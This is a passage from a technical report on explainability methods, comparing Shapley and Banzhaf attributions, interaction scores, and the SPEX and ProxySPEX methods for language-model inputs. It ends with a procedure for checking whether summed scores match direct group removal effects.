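The best-fitting scores are the Banzhaf values from earlier. This always holds when every subset counts equally, because each slope is then the average difference a unit makes over all sets of the other units. With enough random deletions and no Lasso penalty, ContextCite's scores would also approach Banzhaf values, so only the sums for pairs would be guaranteed to match the value of the two units merged into one.

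The best fit has a higher R² but doesn't satisfy completeness, and it estimates the effect of removing the pair less accurately than the Shapley sum does. A higher R² over random subsets therefore doesn't guarantee a better estimate for a particular group.

Shapley values can even have a negative R². Take a product of three inputs that are all 1, with a reference of zero. Each input gets ⅓, so the sums predict ⅓ with one input present and ⅔ with two. The actual output is 0 in both cases, and R² is −0.90. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *ProxySPEX* that SHAP scores had an R² below 0 in earlier tests by Kang and colleagues. Interactions are one likely cause, and noise from estimating hundreds of scores may be another.

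### Products that single scores can't fit

Better estimation can't fix these errors when the model multiplies its inputs. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, prove this by finding the smallest error that any set of single-feature scores could have. They use two kinds of error for a set S:

- Insertion error is the difference between the set's summed score and its solo effect.
- Deletion error is the difference between the summed score and the removal effect.

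They then add up the absolute errors over all subsets.

Take the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with scores a and b. Removing either input, or both, lowers the output by 1, so the total deletion error is

|1 − a| + |1 − b| + |a + b − 1|

The three expressions inside the bars add up to 1, so their absolute values can't add up to less than 1. Scores of (½, ½), (1, 0) and (1, 1) all reach this minimum. The first two mispredict the effect of removing a single input, and the last mispredicts the effect of removing both.

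You and colleagues calculated the minimum for products of up to 20 inputs and conjecture that it grows exponentially. For an even number of inputs d, it has a simple formula. The error is a convex function of the scores and treats all inputs alike, so equal scores can do as well as any others. The best equal score is 2/d, and the total error is then C(d, d/2) − 1, where C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half the inputs:

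| Inputs | Smallest total deletion error | Subsets | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 251 | 1,024 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 184,755 | 1,048,576 | 0.18 |

The total error grows exponentially, mostly because the number of subsets does, and the average error per subset eventually falls. The growth therefore only weakly supports the conclusion by You et al. that models built from single-feature scores can't represent high-dimensional data.

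The average error can also be small when some individual errors are large. If each of 20 inputs has a score of 0.1, the sum predicts that removing one input will lower the output by 0.1, but removing it actually lowers the output by 1. The average is still small because most subsets contain about ten inputs, for which the sum is about right. Insertion errors can be even more misleading. If every input of the product gets a score of 0, the prediction is correct for all of the 1,048,576 subsets except the full input, which the analyst set out to explain.

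Scoring groups of features removes the error. Consider x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ with all three inputs equal to 1. The best single-feature scores for insertion are 0, 1 and 0, with a total error of 2. They predict an output of 1 instead of 0 when only x₂ is present, and 1 instead of 2 when all three inputs are present. If the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} each get a score of 1 instead, and a group counts only when all its members are present, every prediction is right. These group scores are the interaction terms from the start of the report. You et al. prove that a polynomial never needs more groups than it has terms.

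They also build models that predict by adding up groups. An attention module selects up to 20 overlapping groups of image patches or tokens, an existing model makes a prediction from each group separately, and a weighted sum of these predictions is the final output. The sum matches the output exactly because the new model computes its output this way. But it explains the new model, not the original one, and it doesn't show how much each member of a group contributed.

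### Adding the missing interactions

An analyst who can't rebuild the model can instead report the interactions beside the individual scores. The full list of interaction terms is exact but can have 2ⁿ entries for n inputs. In *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, Li and Zhang (2023) therefore look for a shorter list and suggest allowing an error of up to 5% of the difference between the output and the baseline.

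*Faith-Shap* (2022) keeps only the interactions up to a chosen size and adjusts their scores to fit v as closely as possible. The fit must be exact with nothing present and with everything present. With single scores only, it gives the ordinary Shapley values. With pairs included in the three-unit game, it gives the units 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5, and the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} get 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5:

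| | Actual | Shapley values | With pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with {1,2} alone | 5 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Fall when {1,2} is missing | 12 | 9 | 12.5 |
| Output with all three | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| R² | | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Pair scores reduce the error for {1,2} from 4 and 3 points to half a point each, but they don't show which pairs interact. The pair {1,2} gets 1.5 although its own interaction term is 0, because its score includes part of the three-way term.

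The library shapiq offers several interaction scores, including this one, and *shapiq* (2024) lists more than a dozen ways to estimate Shapley values or interactions. Scoring every interaction is difficult because there are so many. Twenty inputs have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, while 300 inputs have 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. Kang and colleagues report that earlier methods that score every interaction work only for up to about 20 inputs.

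### Searching for interactions in long texts

Kang and colleagues give the example of a film review with the words "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose the sentiment score is 0 without "never" and "fails", −1 with either word alone, and +1 with both. The interaction term is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 0 = 3. Each word gets half of it, so each has a Shapley value of −1 + 1.5 = +0.5. The sum of +1 is correct for the phrase, but the separate scores are misleading. Removing "never" turns praise into criticism and lowers the score by 2, four times its Shapley value.

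SPEX looks for such combinations without checking them all. It writes v as a weighted sum of parity functions, each of which is +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of masked inputs in some set is even or odd. Usually only a few of these functions have large weights. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, which can recover a message from a noisy signal, and then decodes which sets have the large weights. The parity weights can then be converted to interaction terms.

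On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, SPEX reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately. For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. But with 100 inputs, SPEX takes about 20,000 model calls to explain one output.

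ProxySPEX reduces that number about tenfold. It runs the language model on random masks, trains boosted trees to predict the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 parity weights were enough to match the trees' accuracy. The method relies on large interactions having large sub-interactions, which make them easier for trees to find. In two tasks, Butler and colleagues found that removing one member from a strong interaction left a set that was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time.

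Part of this pattern comes from using parity functions. A plain product of three inputs has only one interaction term, but it has parity weights of equal size on all eight subsets. So the result doesn't show that a model with a strong three-way interaction term must also have strong pairwise ones.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) masks for an input with n units, which gives the following numbers of model calls per explanation:

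| Task | Model | Units | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | DistilBERT | 256–512 words | 4,096–36,864 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 64–128 sentences | 768–7,168 |
| DROP | Llama-3-8B | 256–512 words | 4,096–36,864 |
| Matching images with captions | CLIP | 60–85 patches and words | about 700–4,400 |

On average over these tasks, ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more faithful than a Lasso that scores each feature individually, the kind of model that ContextCite fits. The Lasso stopped improving as the number of masks grew, as expected if interactions caused its remaining error. ProxySPEX kept improving, but SPEX needed many masks to compete with the Lasso.

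This gain is moderate, and it takes a lot of computation compared with ContextCite's 32 to 256 calls. Accuracy was also measured on texts with about half their units masked, and it may differ when only one paragraph is missing. If the analyst knows which group matters, removing it takes one extra call. Searching for interactions makes more sense when nobody knows which units belong together.

### A procedure for checking a sum

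Before publishing summed scores, an analyst can check them as follows:

1. Decide what the sum is supposed to estimate, such as the group's removal effect, solo effect or merged value. Fix the output scale and the way of removing inputs, and decide how large an error would mislead the reader.
2. Draw a random sample of cases. Separately, pick some difficult ones, such as decisions close to a threshold or groups whose members have large scores of opposite sign.
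3. Compute the chosen group score directly. With fixed reference values, ten groups and 200 cases need 2,000 model calls for the removal effects, besides the 200 original predictions.
4. Compare the direct score with the sum in every case, and record the size and sign of the difference as well as any correlation.
5. If the differences are too large, publish the direct scores. Otherwise the sums are good enough for this question.

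If 100 randomly chosen cases all pass, the analyst can be about 95% confident that the sum fails in fewer than 3% of cases. The difficult cases don't belong in this calculation, because the analyst didn't choose them at random.

To find out which groups cause a disagreement, the analyst can remove two of them together. For groups A and B, the quantity

v(N) − v(N without A) − v(N without B) + v(N without both)

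adds up all the interaction terms that involve both groups. For {1,2} and {3} in the three-unit game, it is 17 − 5 − 5 + 0 = 7. For two sentences that state the same fact, either of which is enough for the answer, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Checking every pair among ten groups takes 45 more calls per case.

When the result is large, the report can list the interaction on its own line, as in "A alone, B alone, A and B together", or merge the two groups. Merging makes sense for the repeated sentences because the reader only needs to know that the fact mattered. A separate line is probably better for a borrower's income and payment history, because the borrower could act on either one.

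These tests all depend on how the analyst removes an input. Ancona and colleagues set inputs to zero, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete sentences, and Kang and colleagues insert mask symbols. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves praise, but masking it leaves a gap that could stand for "not" or "very". If the scores use one kind of removal and the test uses another, the two may disagree even when the inputs don't interact in the model. The test should therefore start with the same v as the scores.

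But using the same v can hide a problem that the scores and the test share, such as a row that belongs to two categories at once. Ancona and colleagues also point out that a baseline value can be a real input, so the model gets the same input whether a feature is missing or actually zero. The direct test is therefore worth repeating with a second kind of removal. If deleting a paragraph lowers an answer's log-probability by 3, but replacing it with an unrelated paragraph of the same length lowers it by only 1, some of the first drop may come from the shorter prompt rather than the missing information.
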